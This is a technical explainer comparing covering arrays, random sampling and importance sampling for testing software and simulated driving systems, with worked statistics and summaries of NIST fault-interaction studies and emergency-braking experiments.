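The number of rows in any covering array must grow at least logarithmically with the number of parameters, k. Any two columns must differ, because two identical columns would never show different levels in the same row. With N rows and v levels, only vᴺ different columns exist, so N must be at least the logarithm of k to the base v. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) reports that for pairs, the growth rate at large k is known exactly. Each doubling of the number of parameters eventually adds about v/2 rows, or five rows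 for ten-level parameters. For higher strengths, the paper reports that even the leading term was not known precisely.

Sarkar and Colbourn also turn the proof into ways of building arrays. One method adds rows one at a time. Before adding each row, a program computes how many combinations would remain uncovered, on average, if the row were random. Some row must do at least as well as that average, and the program finds one. This method produced many of the smallest arrays known at the time, but the program has to keep track of which combinations it has already covered, and 54 three-level parameters at strength 6 have 18,828,003,285 combinations.

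Their other method needs far less memory. It starts with a random table that covers nearly every combination, then adds one row for each combination missing. In the same example, the existence proof guarantees an array of 17,236 rows, and the best array then known had 17,197. But 12,402 random rows leave only about 760 combinations uncovered, so adding a row for each gives an array of 13,162. The method works well because random rows each cover many new combinations at first but very few near the end. Likewise, after 141 random runs of the jaywalking scene, a tester could cover the remaining pairs with about six planned runs.

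### What a clean set of random tests proves

Random sampling can also bound the policy's failure rate p, the probability that it fails a scenario drawn from the sampling distribution, regardless of which combinations the tests cover. If the draws are independent, the policy passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e⁻³, or 5%, when p = 3/n. A policy that fails more often than 3/n would therefore pass all n tests less than 5% of the time, so a tester who sees no failures in n tests can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

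The limit is 6.4% after 47 clean runs, 1.5% after 200 and 0.1% after 3,000. (Solving the equation exactly gives 6.2% for 47 runs and barely changes the others.) If one of the n runs fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if two fail, to about 6.3/n. The 95% describes the procedure, so someone who uses it on many policies will state a limit that is too low for at most one in twenty of them.

This argument holds for a failure region of any shape. The failures may come from one pair of levels, from a complicated condition on all sixteen parameters, or, if the tester draws speeds from the whole range, from a walking speed between two of the listed levels. The argument also holds when a combination leads to failure only some of the time. If fog with a white Vehicle 2 leads to a collision in half of the runs that contain both, the pair adds half of its frequency to p.

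The limit does little to rule out rare failures. If 3,000 runs all pass, the limit is one failure in 1,000 scenes. In a day, a fleet that met 10,000 such scenes could still have up to ten collisions.

Random sampling is surprisingly strong, however, against the faults that covering arrays target. If some pair of levels in the jaywalking scene always caused a failure, the failure rate under uniform sampling would be at least 1/25, and 74 random tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. So 74 clean runs are enough to exclude such a pair with 95% confidence, even though about 256 are needed to be equally confident of having tested every pair. Fewer runs are enough because the tests only have to include the faulty pair, which is the same whatever tests are drawn. Random sampling needs three or four times as many runs as the array for full coverage, but that ratio overstates its disadvantage.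 The array needs 47 runs to exclude the pair with certainty, and random sampling needs about 1.6 times as many to exclude it with 95% confidence. For a faulty triple of five-level parameters, the number of random runs rises to 373, while an array of strength 3 needs at least 125 rows.

### Why the rows of an array do not support the same limit

The 3/n rule does not apply to the 47 rows of the covering array, so those tests cannot provide both guarantees. The rule comes from multiplying together the chances of passing each of n tests, which is correct only if each test is drawn independently from the distribution. A generator chooses each row of a covering array based on the other rows.

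A test set that covers every pair of parameter values can still miss a common failure. For three two-level parameters, the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 contain every pair. A system that fails whenever an odd number of its parameters are set to 1 would pass all four tests, even though it fails in half of all configurations. Four tests drawn independently at random would all pass only one time in sixteen.

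Randomizing the array does not make its tests independent. If the tester tosses a coin for each parameter to decide whether to swap the meanings of 0 and 1, each test is equally likely to be any configuration, so the share of failed tests is correct on average. But the four tests still pass or fail together, so all four pass half the time instead of one time in sixteen, as independent tests would. Tests chosen with Halton sequences, which spread them evenly over continuous ranges, are not independent either, so the 3/n limit does not apply to them.

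The limit also holds only if the developer settles on the policy before looking at the sample, and this condition is easy to break with a learned policy. Suppose some of the 200 runs fail and the developer retrains the policy on those scenes. If the same 200 runs then pass, they provide little evidence about the failure rate, because the training may have fixed only those scenes. The developer needs a new sample to calculate a limit for the retrained policy.

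### More parameters, fewer tests and constraints

*Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* (Arcuri and Briand, 2012) compares random testing with covering arrays for systems with many optional features. It proves that, without constraints, random testing becomes more effective as the number of features increases and is as effective as combinatorial testing in the limit.

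The reason is that an array must grow with the number of parameters, whereas the chance that one random test contains a given combination stays the same. The smallest array sizes are known for two-level parameters at strength 2. Ten parameters need six rows, and six random tests have an 82% chance of containing a given pair of levels. A thousand parameters need 14 rows, and 14 random tests have a 98% chance. A million parameters need 24 rows, and 24 random tests have a 99.9% chance.

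This convergence concerns one particular fault. A thousand two-level parameters have almost two million pairs of levels, and 14 random tests still miss about 35,600 of them. Arcuri and Briand point out that generating an array for hundreds or thousands of features takes considerable computation, so a tester may do better to use that time running more random tests. This argument is weaker for driving simulations, where the scene has sixteen parameters and running the simulator takes far longer than generating the array.

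Their second result concerns testers who cannot run a full array. Random testing guarantees a minimum probability of detecting a fault at every interaction level (the number of parameters involved in the fault). In the jaywalking scene, 47 random tests have at least a 31% chance of containing any given combination of values from three five-level parameters, and a 7% chance for four. The pairwise array can contain up to 38% of the three-way combinations, but its rows are fixed. If the faulty combination is missing, rerunning the array will never find it, whereas each new set of 47 random tests has another 31% chance of including it. A tester who stops after 20 random tests has had a 56% chance of including any given pair of values from two five-level parameters, while the first 20 rows of an array come with no guarantee for a particular pair.

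Constraints on which configurations are valid reverse the comparison. Arcuri and Briand show that random testing can then do arbitrarily worse than combinatorial testing. For example, suppose a system has 30 switches, and switch 1 can be on only if the other 29 are off. There are 2²⁹ valid configurations with switch 1 off and only one with it on. A tester who draws uniformly from the valid configurations will try switch 1 about once in 537 million tests, and each additional switch that must be off roughly doubles that number. A covering array of any strength, however, has to include the configuration with switch 1 on.

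Real products come close to this. *t-wise Coverage by Uniform Sampling* (Oh, Gazzillo and Batory, 2019) studied a model of financial software with 771 features, 7,241 logical clauses and 9.7 × 10¹⁴ valid configurations. Five random configurations covered more than 35% of the valid pairs of feature choices, but 1,518 covered only 47.6%. Nearly two-fifths of the individual choices occurred in fewer than one configuration in 10,000. Most of the others occurred in more than 90% of configurations, so nearly all the tests repeated them.

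Oh and colleagues could predict these results by replacing v⁻ᵗ in the coverage formula with the true share of valid configurations that contain each combination, then averaging over all combinations. By this calculation, ten million tests would probably still miss over 30% of the pairs.

Constraints make arrays harder to build too. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains that finding the smallest pairwise array for on-off switches is easy without constraints but NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden. But a larger array than necessary only adds extra tests, whereas random tests miss the rare combinations. Sampling from a different distribution can avoid much of this problem. For example, if the tester with the thirty switches tosses a coin for switch 1 before setting the others, switch 1 will be on in about half of the tests.

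### Which distribution to sample from

The 3/n limit applies only to the distribution that produced the tests. Uniform sampling of the jaywalking scene puts fog in half of the runs and gives the jaywalker the top speed in a quarter of them. A failure rate below 1.5% under that distribution does not establish that the policy would fail less than 1.5% of the time on the road.

Uniform sampling is often better for finding faults than sampling that matches real traffic. Suppose that fog with a white Vehicle 2 always leads to a collision, and that on real streets 1% of such scenes have fog and 25% have a white Vehicle 2. The pair then occurs in one real scene in 400. Under uniform sampling it occurs in one run in ten, so 29 runs have a 95% chance of including it. Sampling that matches real traffic needs about 1,200 runs for the same chance. If all 1,200 of those runs pass, though, the tester can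 say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 400 real scenes of this kind end in failure, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know.

A tester can use results from uniform sampling to limit the failure rate in real traffic, but the limit can be too loose to be useful. If no scenario is more than w times as common on the road as in the tests, the failure rate on the road is at most w times the failure rate in the tests. Suppose the sixteen parameters vary independently and the most common level of each is 1.5 times as frequent on the road as in the tests. The scenario that combines all these levels is then 1.5¹⁶, or about 657, times as common on the road. After 3,000 clean uniform runs, a limit of 0.1% on the test failure rate would become a limit of 657 × 0.1%, or about 66%, on the road.

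Matching real traffic requires measuring how often fog, fast walkers and white cars occur, and how often they occur together. Even a perfectly matched distribution over the sixteen parameters describes real streets only at the one sun height the simulation uses.

### Estimating rare failures

Good driving systems fail rarely, so testing them by sampling from real traffic is very slow. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one scene in a million ends in a collision, a tester needs about three million collision-free runs. The problem is worse on real roads. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) call traditional validation by mileage infeasible.

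Importance sampling can estimate a rare failure rate with far fewer runs. The tester draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in real traffic and corrects for this by giving each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the tests. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs. On average, it equals the true rate, provided that every scenario in which the policy can fail on the road has some chance of being tested.

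Suppose that 1% of real jaywalking scenes have fog and, independently, 1% have a running pedestrian. The policy collides in 20% of the scenes with both and never otherwise, so its true failure rate is 1 in 50,000. Two hundred runs drawn from real traffic would almost certainly show no failure. Suppose the tester instead draws fog in half of the runs and a running pedestrian in half. About 50 of the 200 runs have both, and about ten of those fail. Each failure gets a weight of (0.01 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0004, so the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0004 / 200, or 1 in 50,000. The standard error of this estimate is about 31% of the true value. Sampling from real traffic would take about 526,000 runs to reach the same precision.

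The gain depends on guessing correctly where the failures are. In this example, an ordinary scene without fog or running has a weight of (0.99 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.9. A single failure there would raise the estimate by two percentage points, a thousand times the true rate. If such failures are uncommon, 200 runs may include none of them, and the estimate will look precise but be much too low. An engineer may know that fog and speed are the dangerous conditions for a hand-written braking rule, but such a guess is less reliable for a learned policy.

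Importance sampling also weakens the 3/n limit. If all 200 of these runs pass, the failure rate under the test distribution is below 1.5%, but ordinary scenes are 3.9 times as common on the road as in the tests, so the limit for real traffic is 5.9%. Two hundred runs drawn from real traffic would have given a limit of 1.5%. A common compromise is to draw each run from either real traffic or the more dangerous distribution, chosen by coin toss. Every real scenario then has at least half its real probability in the tests, so no weight exceeds 2, and 200 runs without a failure put the real failure rate below 3%.

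## Why combinations of a few parameters catch most ordinary software faults

A program with 34 on-off switches has about 17 billion possible settings. But 33 tests can include every combination of any three switches, and 85 tests can include every combination of any four, according to the tutorial *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019). How useful the 85 tests are depends on whether four switches are enough to trigger the program's faults or whether a typical fault needs, say, ten. This can't be worked out mathematically for real software, so in 1999 researchers at NIST began counting how many conditions it took to trigger real failures.

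### Counting the conditions behind real failures

Suppose a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes. This failure needs two conditions, so pairwise tests that include both values would find it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) use this example in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* to explain that they counted how many conditions must hold together before a failure appears.

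The first data came from 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, only 109 came with enough detail to count the conditions. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) then went through the bug databases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, both of them early releases. For the 2004 study, the researchers classified 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system that stores and analyses scientific data. Other groups had published partial figures for operating system functions and for Remote Agent, planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. The table gives the main cumulative shares of failures:

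| Software | Source of the failures | One condition | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Recalls of products in use | 65% | 97% | about 99% |
| NASA data system | Reports during development | 67% | 93% | 98% |
| Apache web server | Bug database | about 40% | about 70% | almost 90% |
| Operating system functions | Errors in 15 commercial systems | over 80% | – | – |
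| Remote Agent, finding a valid plan | Bugs in the planner | – | 88% | – |
| Remote Agent, engine interface | Bugs in the interface | – | 50% | – |

NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies, and in each the most complicated failure needed between four and six conditions. The maximum was four for medical failures, and no browser or server failure needed more than six. Five of the studies counted accidental programming mistakes. The sixth used seeded faults, which researchers insert on purpose, in a module of TCAS, the system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, so its result depends partly on which mistakes the researchers thought of inserting.

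NIST calls the pattern the interaction rule: most failures involve one or two parameters, and progressively fewer involve three or more. Testing only pairs can still miss many faults. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report estimates from other studies that pairwise tests could find between 50% and 97% of faults. NIST recommends testing four-way to six-way combinations where the software must be very reliable.

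The 233 recalls without enough detail may have included more of the complicated failures, because a failure that needs five conditions is harder to pin down than one that needs a single condition. The browser and server data may instead overstate the number of conditions, because the researchers counted a condition even when a report did not make clear whether it mattered. A failure listed with six conditions may have needed fewer. All the counts leave out faults that have never caused a noticed failure, and faults that need many conditions at once are the most likely to be missing. Even if the 109 recalls were a random sample of all such failures, finding none that needed more than four conditions would still allow up to about 3% of failures to need more, by the 3/n rule.

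### An experiment with every combination

One NIST experiment largely avoids these gaps because the testers also had results for every combination of the chosen levels. It used the Document Object Model, a standard for how browsers represent web pages and handle events such as clicks and key presses. NIST's full set of 36,626 tests covered all combinations, and Kuhn and colleagues compared it with covering arrays:

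| Strength | Tests | Share of the full set | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 702 | 1.9% | 27 |
| 3 | 1,342 | 3.7% | 27 |
| 4 | 1,818 | 5.0% | 72 |
| 5 | 2,742 | 7.5% | 72 |
| 6 | 4,227 | 11.5% | 72 |

The 4-way tests found all 72 failures with a twentieth as many tests as the full set. But going from pairs to triples added 640 tests and found no new failures. A tester who took that as a sign that no failures remained would have missed 45 of the 72. Without the full set's results, nobody could have distinguished this plateau from the one after strength 4, when there were no failures left to find.

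The same tutorial reports a trial on subway control software. The company's 438 tests had found seven bugs in four packages. Students at the University of Texas at Dallas found 22 bugs with 296 combinatorial tests, but missed one of the original seven.

### Short conditions in hand-written code

The usual explanation for the interaction rule is the way people write programs. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of a program that checks whether the pressure is below 10 and, if so, whether the volume is above 300. The faulty line runs only if both are true. The program may read thirty other inputs, but none of them affects whether it reaches that line. The number of parameters needed to trigger the fault is therefore the number the program checks before reaching the line.

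To check this, the NIST group examined 7,685 conditions from "if" and "while" statements in avionics software. The number of parameters in each condition followed roughly the same distribution as the number involved in each fault in software that had not yet been tested.

Testing and everyday use then remove the simplest faults first. Suppose every parameter has four levels and a program starts with 60 faults that each need one particular level, 30 that need a particular pair of levels and 10 that need a particular triple. Fifty random tests will almost certainly include every single level, but they miss a given pair 4% of the time and a given triple 45% of the time. If the programmers repair everything the tests reveal, about one of the faults that need a pair and four or five of those that need a triple remain on average. Kacker and Kuhn (2016), in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution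 During Testing*, built a model from the same two factors, the distribution of branch conditions and the share of combinations already tested. The model closely reproduces the observed fault counts.

The model implies that faults in finished products should be harder to trigger than faults in software under development. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found the reverse. Pairs of conditions accounted for a larger share of the medical recalls than of the failures in NASA's unfinished system. The medical programs were mostly smaller, which may explain some of the difference. But simple faults can survive until release if nobody tests the value that triggers them. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because of a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than its predecessor ever reached.

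The number of parameters involved in a fault also depends on how the tester describes the input. A find-and-replace function takes two strings, each with unlimited possible values. One real security flaw appeared when the search string and its replacement were both one character long. If the tester treats the length of each string as a parameter and includes length one, the flaw depends on two parameter values and pairwise tests find it. If the tester instead lists a few sample strings and none is one character long, a covering array of any strength will miss the flaw.

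### The branch coverage condition

A program branches wherever it chooses between two routes, as at an "if" statement. Branch coverage is the share of these routes that a set of tests makes the program take. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2015), in *Measuring and Specifying Combinatorial Coverage of Test Input Configurations*, connect it with combinatorial coverage. For branches that depend on t parameters, tests reach every branch if

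M_t + B_t > 1

where M_t is the share of the t-way combinations that the tests contain and B_t is the smallest share that leads into any one branch. The reasoning takes one step. The tests leave out a share 1 − M_t of the combinations. If that is less than B_t, the missing combinations cannot include all of those that lead into a branch.

In the pressure example, suppose the tester lists five pressures, two of them below 10, and four volumes, one of them above 300. That makes 20 combinations:

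| Branch | Combinations that reach it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure below 10, volume above 300 (faulty) | 2 × 1 = 2 | 10% |
| Pressure below 10, volume 300 or less | 2 × 3 = 6 | 30% |
| Pressure 10 or more | 3 × 4 = 12 | 60% |

So B₂ is 0.1. If the tests contain 18 of the 20 combinations, the sum is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, which is not enough, because the two missing combinations may be the two that reach the faulty line. With 19 combinations, the sum is 1.05, and the tests must include at least one of the two that reach it.

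A covering array of strength 2 has M₂ = 1, so it meets the condition whenever B₂ is above zero. B₂ is zero if the tester lists no volume above 300, and then even an array of higher strength never runs the faulty line. An aircraft example in the 2019 tutorial has a similar gap. Lockheed Martin engineers spent months finding out what was damaging a fin on the F-16 fighter, and the causes included flight at Mach 0.95 and 0.97. The levels the tutorial lists for a combinatorial study go straight from Mach 0.9 to Mach 1.0.

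NIST therefore advises testers to measure branch coverage and, if coverage is well below 100%, to revise the input model or raise the strength. Coverage can stay low even at high strength. In *On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs*, Czerwonka generated 100 test sets at each strength from 1 to 5 for four small Windows programs. For the file comparison program fc, a typical set grew from 81 tests at strength 2 to about 3,600 at strength 5, yet no set reached more than 68.1% of the branches. The best sets for two of the other programs reached 63.3% and 54.5%. Some of the missing branches may need more than five parameters or be impossible to reach, but others probably depend on something the input model left out. Coverage also varied among test sets of the same strength. For findstr, a text search program, 24 of the 100 three-way sets reached fewer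 branches than the worst pairwise set.

A test can also reach a branch without triggering its fault. A line that divides by the pressure runs whenever the pressure is below 10 but fails only when the pressure is zero.

### Programs that depend on time and order

The strongest evidence against the interaction rule comes from train-control software. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) describes an experiment with 37 industrial programs averaging about ten inputs and 1,209 lines of code. Software generated 1,368 faulty versions by changing one element at a time, such as replacing an AND with an exclusive OR. The researchers concluded that faults may involve more parameters than earlier work suggested, and that 4-way tests may not be enough.

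These faults were artificial, so the result is weaker evidence of how often programmers make complicated mistakes. But the difficulty may also come from how the programs run. They read the inputs and update the outputs in a repeating cycle, and many contain timers. The output can therefore depend on inputs from earlier cycles, which a table of input levels does not record. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo had already warned that their findings might not apply to software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events.

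Driving also depends on the order and timing of events. A pedestrian who steps out before the car brakes creates a different problem from one who steps out afterwards. Testers can cover order separately. Six events have 720 possible orders, but ten tests are enough to include every order of any three events, with other events allowed in between.

### Comparisons with random testing

Even if faults involve few parameters, random tests might find them just as well. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei tested this in *Random vs. Combinatorial Methods for Discrete Event Simulation*. Their program, Simured, simulates the network that connects the processors of a grid computer. It has 14 parameters with two to five levels each, which makes 31,457,280 configurations. The researchers looked for deadlocks, in which parts of the network wait for one another and nothing moves. They ran each array with five different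 numbers of data packets, and for each number they also ran eight random test sets of the same size:

| Strength | Tests | Deadlocks found by the array | Average for random sets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.0035 |
| 3 | 161 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 752 | 14 | 10.1 to 13.3 | 0.024 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. At the usual threshold of 0.05, random testing was significantly better at strength 2, there was no significant difference at strength 3, and the array was significantly better at strength 4.

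Kuhn and colleagues attribute the first result to larger combinations. The pairwise array contained every pair, but the random sets contained more four-way and five-way combinations, so they were more likely to cause deadlocks that need four or five parameters. The paper reports four-way coverage of 49.9% for the random sets and 42.9% for the array. These figures cannot be shares of all four-way combinations, because each test contains 1,001 of them, so 28 tests contain at most 28,028 of the 157,948 that exist, or 18%. The explanation may still be right if the array's free entries all had the same default level, because its rows would then repeat many of the larger combinations.

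Chance is a simpler explanation. Random sets of 28 tests found 0.58 deadlocks on average, so more than half of all such sets would find none, as the array did. The p-value makes the result look much more decisive because the calculation treats the five packet counts as five separate trials of the array, although the array's configurations were the same each time. Chance could also explain the array's win at strength 4. Random sets of 752 tests averaged 11.7 deadlocks, and at that rate a random set would find 14 or more almost three times in ten.

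The experiment also doesn't show how many parameters a deadlock needs. Both methods found more deadlocks at higher strengths, but the higher strengths also used more tests, and the share of tests that deadlocked stayed near 2% for nearly every test set. About 1.6% of random tests deadlocked, so roughly half a million of the 31 million configurations must lead to a deadlock. The 2019 tutorial presents deadlocks as far rarer, at about four in ten million, because it divides the 14 deadlocks by all 31 million configurations.

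A much broader comparison favours combinatorial testing more clearly. *An Empirical Comparison of Combinatorial Testing, Random Testing and Adaptive Random Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2020) covered nine real programs and 1,683 test settings, which differed in how rare the failures were and how much the tester knew about the parameters and constraints. Adaptive random testing chooses each new test to be unlike the earlier ones. Combinatorial testing did at least as well as both other methods in 98% of the settings, but the methods differed significantly only when failures were rare.

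The exception was programs with many constraints unknown to the tester. For these, a large random set found as many faults as an array and took much less computation to generate. A likely reason is that the program rejects rows that break its constraints, so some of the array's combinations go untested. Testers of driving policies seldom have this problem with the simulator, since they usually build the scene and know which settings it accepts.

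### Why a trained network is different

These results come from programs that people wrote as a series of explicit conditions. A trained network instead calculates its output from sums of inputs multiplied by learned weights. In a common design, each unit outputs its sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This is a kind of branch, but it depends on many numbers at once, whereas a programmer's condition would name two or three parameters.

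Suppose a policy fails only when at least 13 of 16 on-off features of the scene, such as glare, rain and dark clothing, are at their harder level. About 1% of the configurations (697 of 65,536) meet this condition. No combination of 12 or fewer levels is enough to cause the failure, so even a covering array of strength 6 could not guarantee finding it, but 300 uniformly random runs would have a 96% chance of including at least one failing configuration.

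The car in the jaywalking scene combines both kinds of program. Its hand-written controller has a few explicit branches but works from the boxes that the network draws, and no written condition links fog or shirt colour to those boxes. The medical recalls and browser bugs give no estimate of how many features of the scene must combine before the network misses a pedestrian.

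## Direct comparisons on driving systems

Several research groups have run systematic and random test sets on the same driving system in a simulator. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed of these trials. The researchers tested two industrial prototypes of automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car in an emergency when the driver does not. They generated tests with covering arrays, random sampling and a genetic search, all from the same input model, so no method had a better list of parameters.

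### Building the input model from an ontology

The scenes came from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. Its emergency braking protocols describe seven kinds of scene. In three of them, the ego car comes up behind another car that is stationary, moving steadily or braking. In the other four, it meets a pedestrian: an adult crossing from the far side of the road, an adult crossing from the near side, a child stepping out from behind an obstruction, or an adult walking along the road ahead.

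Klück and colleagues described these scenes with an ontology, a formal description of the things in a domain, their attributes and the relations between them. In their ontology, a scene contains the ego vehicle, one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians. Each vehicle and pedestrian has attributes such as starting speed, position and type, with values taken from the Euro NCAP ranges.

A program then converts the ontology into an input model. It makes as many copies of each concept as a scene can contain, so "pedestrian" becomes pedestrian 1 and pedestrian 2. Every attribute of every copy becomes a parameter, and the attribute's values become its levels. The program also writes the constraints. Some exclude scenes in which two road users overlap. Others deal with absent road users. If a scene has only one pedestrian, for example, a constraint sets all seven parameters of pedestrian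 2 to a level called NULL.

An ontology makes it easier to check the input model against the protocols, but the model still lacks anything the ontology's builders left out. This ontology describes only road users, not the shape of the road or the traffic infrastructure, so no test set in the trial could expose a failure that requires a sharp bend.

### Results on two braking systems

The two prototypes, AEB1 and AEB2, each combine a module that detects objects ahead with a function that controls the brakes. Their calibration differs, so they react differently to the same scene.

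Klück and colleagues used a tool based on the IPOG algorithm to generate a pairwise array of 978 tests. They had planned to use only this array, but added a three-way array of 21,418 tests after the pairwise array missed one type of crash. They also drew ten random sets of 978 tests each.

The genetic search starts with 40 scenes and scores each by the lowest time to collision in its run. To choose a scene for the next generation, it picks three at random and keeps the one that came closest to a crash. It then swaps whole road users between some scenes and changes a few values at random. Each search stops after five generations, and six searches make one test set about as large as the pairwise array.

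The researchers sorted crashes into five types: a collision with the vehicle in front, and a front or side collision with either pedestrian. The table counts how many types each test set contained:

| Test set | Tests | Pairs covered | AEB1 crashes | AEB1 crash types | AEB2 crashes | AEB2 crash types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise array | 978 | 100% | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| Random, average of ten sets | 978 | 79.9% | 38.7 | 2.8 | 34.2 | 3.1 |
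| Genetic search, average of ten sets | 897 to 1,024 | about 75% | 197.9 | 3.3 | 396.7 | 3.4 |
| Three-way array | 21,418 | 100% | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

On AEB1, the pairwise array led to no more crashes than random testing, whose ten sets each led to between 29 and 52. On AEB2, it led to 77 crashes, compared with 18 to 49 for the random sets. The array also found at least as many types of crash as any single random set, though the margin was sometimes small. On AEB1, one random set found four types, including the collision with the front vehicle that the array missed. On AEB2, the array's fifth type appeared in only one crash.

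Genetic search produced about five times as many crashes as random testing on AEB1 and almost twelve times as many on AEB2. On average, its test sets contained fewer crash types than the pairwise array, although one set contained all five on AEB1. Klück and colleagues explain that once the search finds crashes with pedestrian 1, it concentrates on similar scenes and becomes less likely to find one with pedestrian 2. Pedestrian 1 steps out from the right, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle, whereas pedestrian 2 first has to cross the oncoming lane in full view. Hundreds of crashes in one set may therefore result from a single weakness, which gives a developer many examples to debug but little evidence of how many different weaknesses the system has.

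The paper concludes that covering arrays and genetic search are both generally better than random testing, and it describes the three-way array as guaranteed to cover all five crash types. The array cannot guarantee this, because a crash type is an outcome, and producing it may require a particular combination of four parameters or a speed between two of the tested levels. Klück and colleagues did not identify which combinations caused the crashes and left that to future work, so the result does not show that three parameters are enough to produce every type.

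### Was it the coverage?

The three-way array had 21,418 tests and each random set had 978, so the array had more chances to produce a rare crash. Nobody ran a random set as large as the array. The nearest substitute is to pool the ten random sets, which gives 9,780 tests. These produced all five types of crash on AEB1 but only four on AEB2, where a front collision with pedestrian 2 never occurred.

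Crash rates allow a fairer comparison, because they do not depend on the size of the set. The following table gives crashes per 10,000 tests:

| Type of crash | AEB1, three-way array | AEB1, random | AEB2, three-way array | AEB2, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in front | 1 | 1 | 633 | 182 |
| Pedestrian 1, front | 282 | 215 | 57 | 56 |
| Pedestrian 1, side | 466 | 170 | 45 | 110 |
| Pedestrian 2, front | 74 | 8 | 134 | 0 |
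| Pedestrian 2, side | 41 | 2 | 18 | 1 |
| All | 864 | 396 | 886 | 350 |

The array's larger size is enough to explain the difference in AEB1's collisions with the vehicle in front. The array included two such collisions and the random tests included one, so the rates per test were nearly equal. At the random tests' rate, a random set of 21,418 tests would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one, but this estimate is very rough because it is based on a single crash.

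The covering array's larger size cannot explain why it had 286 front collisions with pedestrian 2 on AEB2 when the random tests had none. By the 3/n rule, finding none in 9,780 random tests puts the rate of these collisions below about 0.03%, so a random set as large as the array (21,418 tests) would include at most about seven on average.

Coverage does not explain the array's higher crash rate either, because covering every triple does not make the dangerous ones more frequent. If each parameter had four levels and one particular triple of levels always led to a crash, that triple would occur in one out of 64 random tests on average, and in roughly one out of 64 rows of an array that used all triples about equally often. But the array's overall crash rate was 2.2 times the random rate on AEB1 and 2.5 times on AEB2. On AEB2, the array also had fewer than half as many side collisions with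 pedestrian 1 as the random sets, so its rate was not higher for every type of crash. The array and the random sets must have contained different mixtures of scenes.

The constraints are one likely cause. Klück and colleagues made random tests by choosing a level for every parameter independently, then removed the tests that broke a constraint. Suppose each of pedestrian 2's seven parameters has four real levels besides NULL. A draw then gives seven real levels with probability (4/5)⁷ and seven NULLs with probability (1/5)⁷. Ignoring the rule about overlaps, valid scenes with two pedestrians would outnumber valid scenes with one by 4⁷, or 16,384, to 1. The same happens with vehicles, so nearly every random scene would have three vehicles and two pedestrians. A covering array must include emptier scenes, because it has to combine "one vehicle" and "one pedestrian" with every level that the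 constraints allow.

This could also explain the missing collisions with pedestrian 2, since in a crowded scene the car may well brake for a vehicle or for pedestrian 1 before it gets near pedestrian 2. The crash counts aren't enough to confirm this. Another possible explanation is how IPOG's free entries were filled. A tool that always fills them with the same level, such as a high speed, would change the crash rate without changing the guarantee.

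*Selective Sampling* (Birkemeyer, Pett and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that covering arrays change how crowded the test scenes are. Its example has eight positions around the ego car, each either occupied or empty, which makes 256 possible scenes. Most of these have three to five other vehicles. An algorithm that covered both states of every position needed only two scenes, so each position must be occupied in one scene and empty in the other. If one scene is an empty road, the other has vehicles in all eight positions. The pairwise set of eight scenes and the three-way set of 16 also had a different distribution of vehicle counts from the full 256.

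Constraints may therefore have made the random sets less effective, since Arcuri and Briand warn that they can make random testing arbitrarily worse. If so, a tester can easily fix this by drawing the number of vehicles and pedestrians first, and then drawing values only for those present. Comparing the array with 21,418 random tests made this way would show how much of its success came from covering every triple. The experiment also needs repeating with other arrays, because Klück and colleagues ran each array only once per system. Another array with the same guarantee, made by listing the parameters in a different order, might have given a different number of crashes.

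### Seeded faults in braking and cruise control

Other researchers seed faults in copies of a driving function and count how many a test set exposes. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the share of mutants exposed is the mutation score. Each fault counts once, however many crashes it causes, which avoids a weakness of crash counts.

Birkemeyer, Pett and colleagues applied it to two emergency-braking functions in *Feature-Interaction Sampling for Scenario-based Testing of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022). Choosing scenes by interaction coverage greatly reduced the testing effort while maintaining the mutation score. Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, reported using up to 96% fewer scenarios. This shows that a small, well-spread set can be enough to detect seeded faults like these, but not whether a random set of the same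 size would do as well.

Birkemeyer and Schaefer compared covering sets with random ones on an adaptive cruise control, a function that adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Their model of motorway driving allows 152 trillion scenarios. They made 62 mutants and tested them with sets of seven scenarios, enough to cover every level at least once, and of 80, enough to cover every pair of levels. For each method they averaged over ten versions of the set. Pairwise sets exposed more mutants than the smaller ones. Random sets of equal size had a similar median score, but their scores varied more. A tester who can run only one set is therefore more likely to get a poor one with random sampling.

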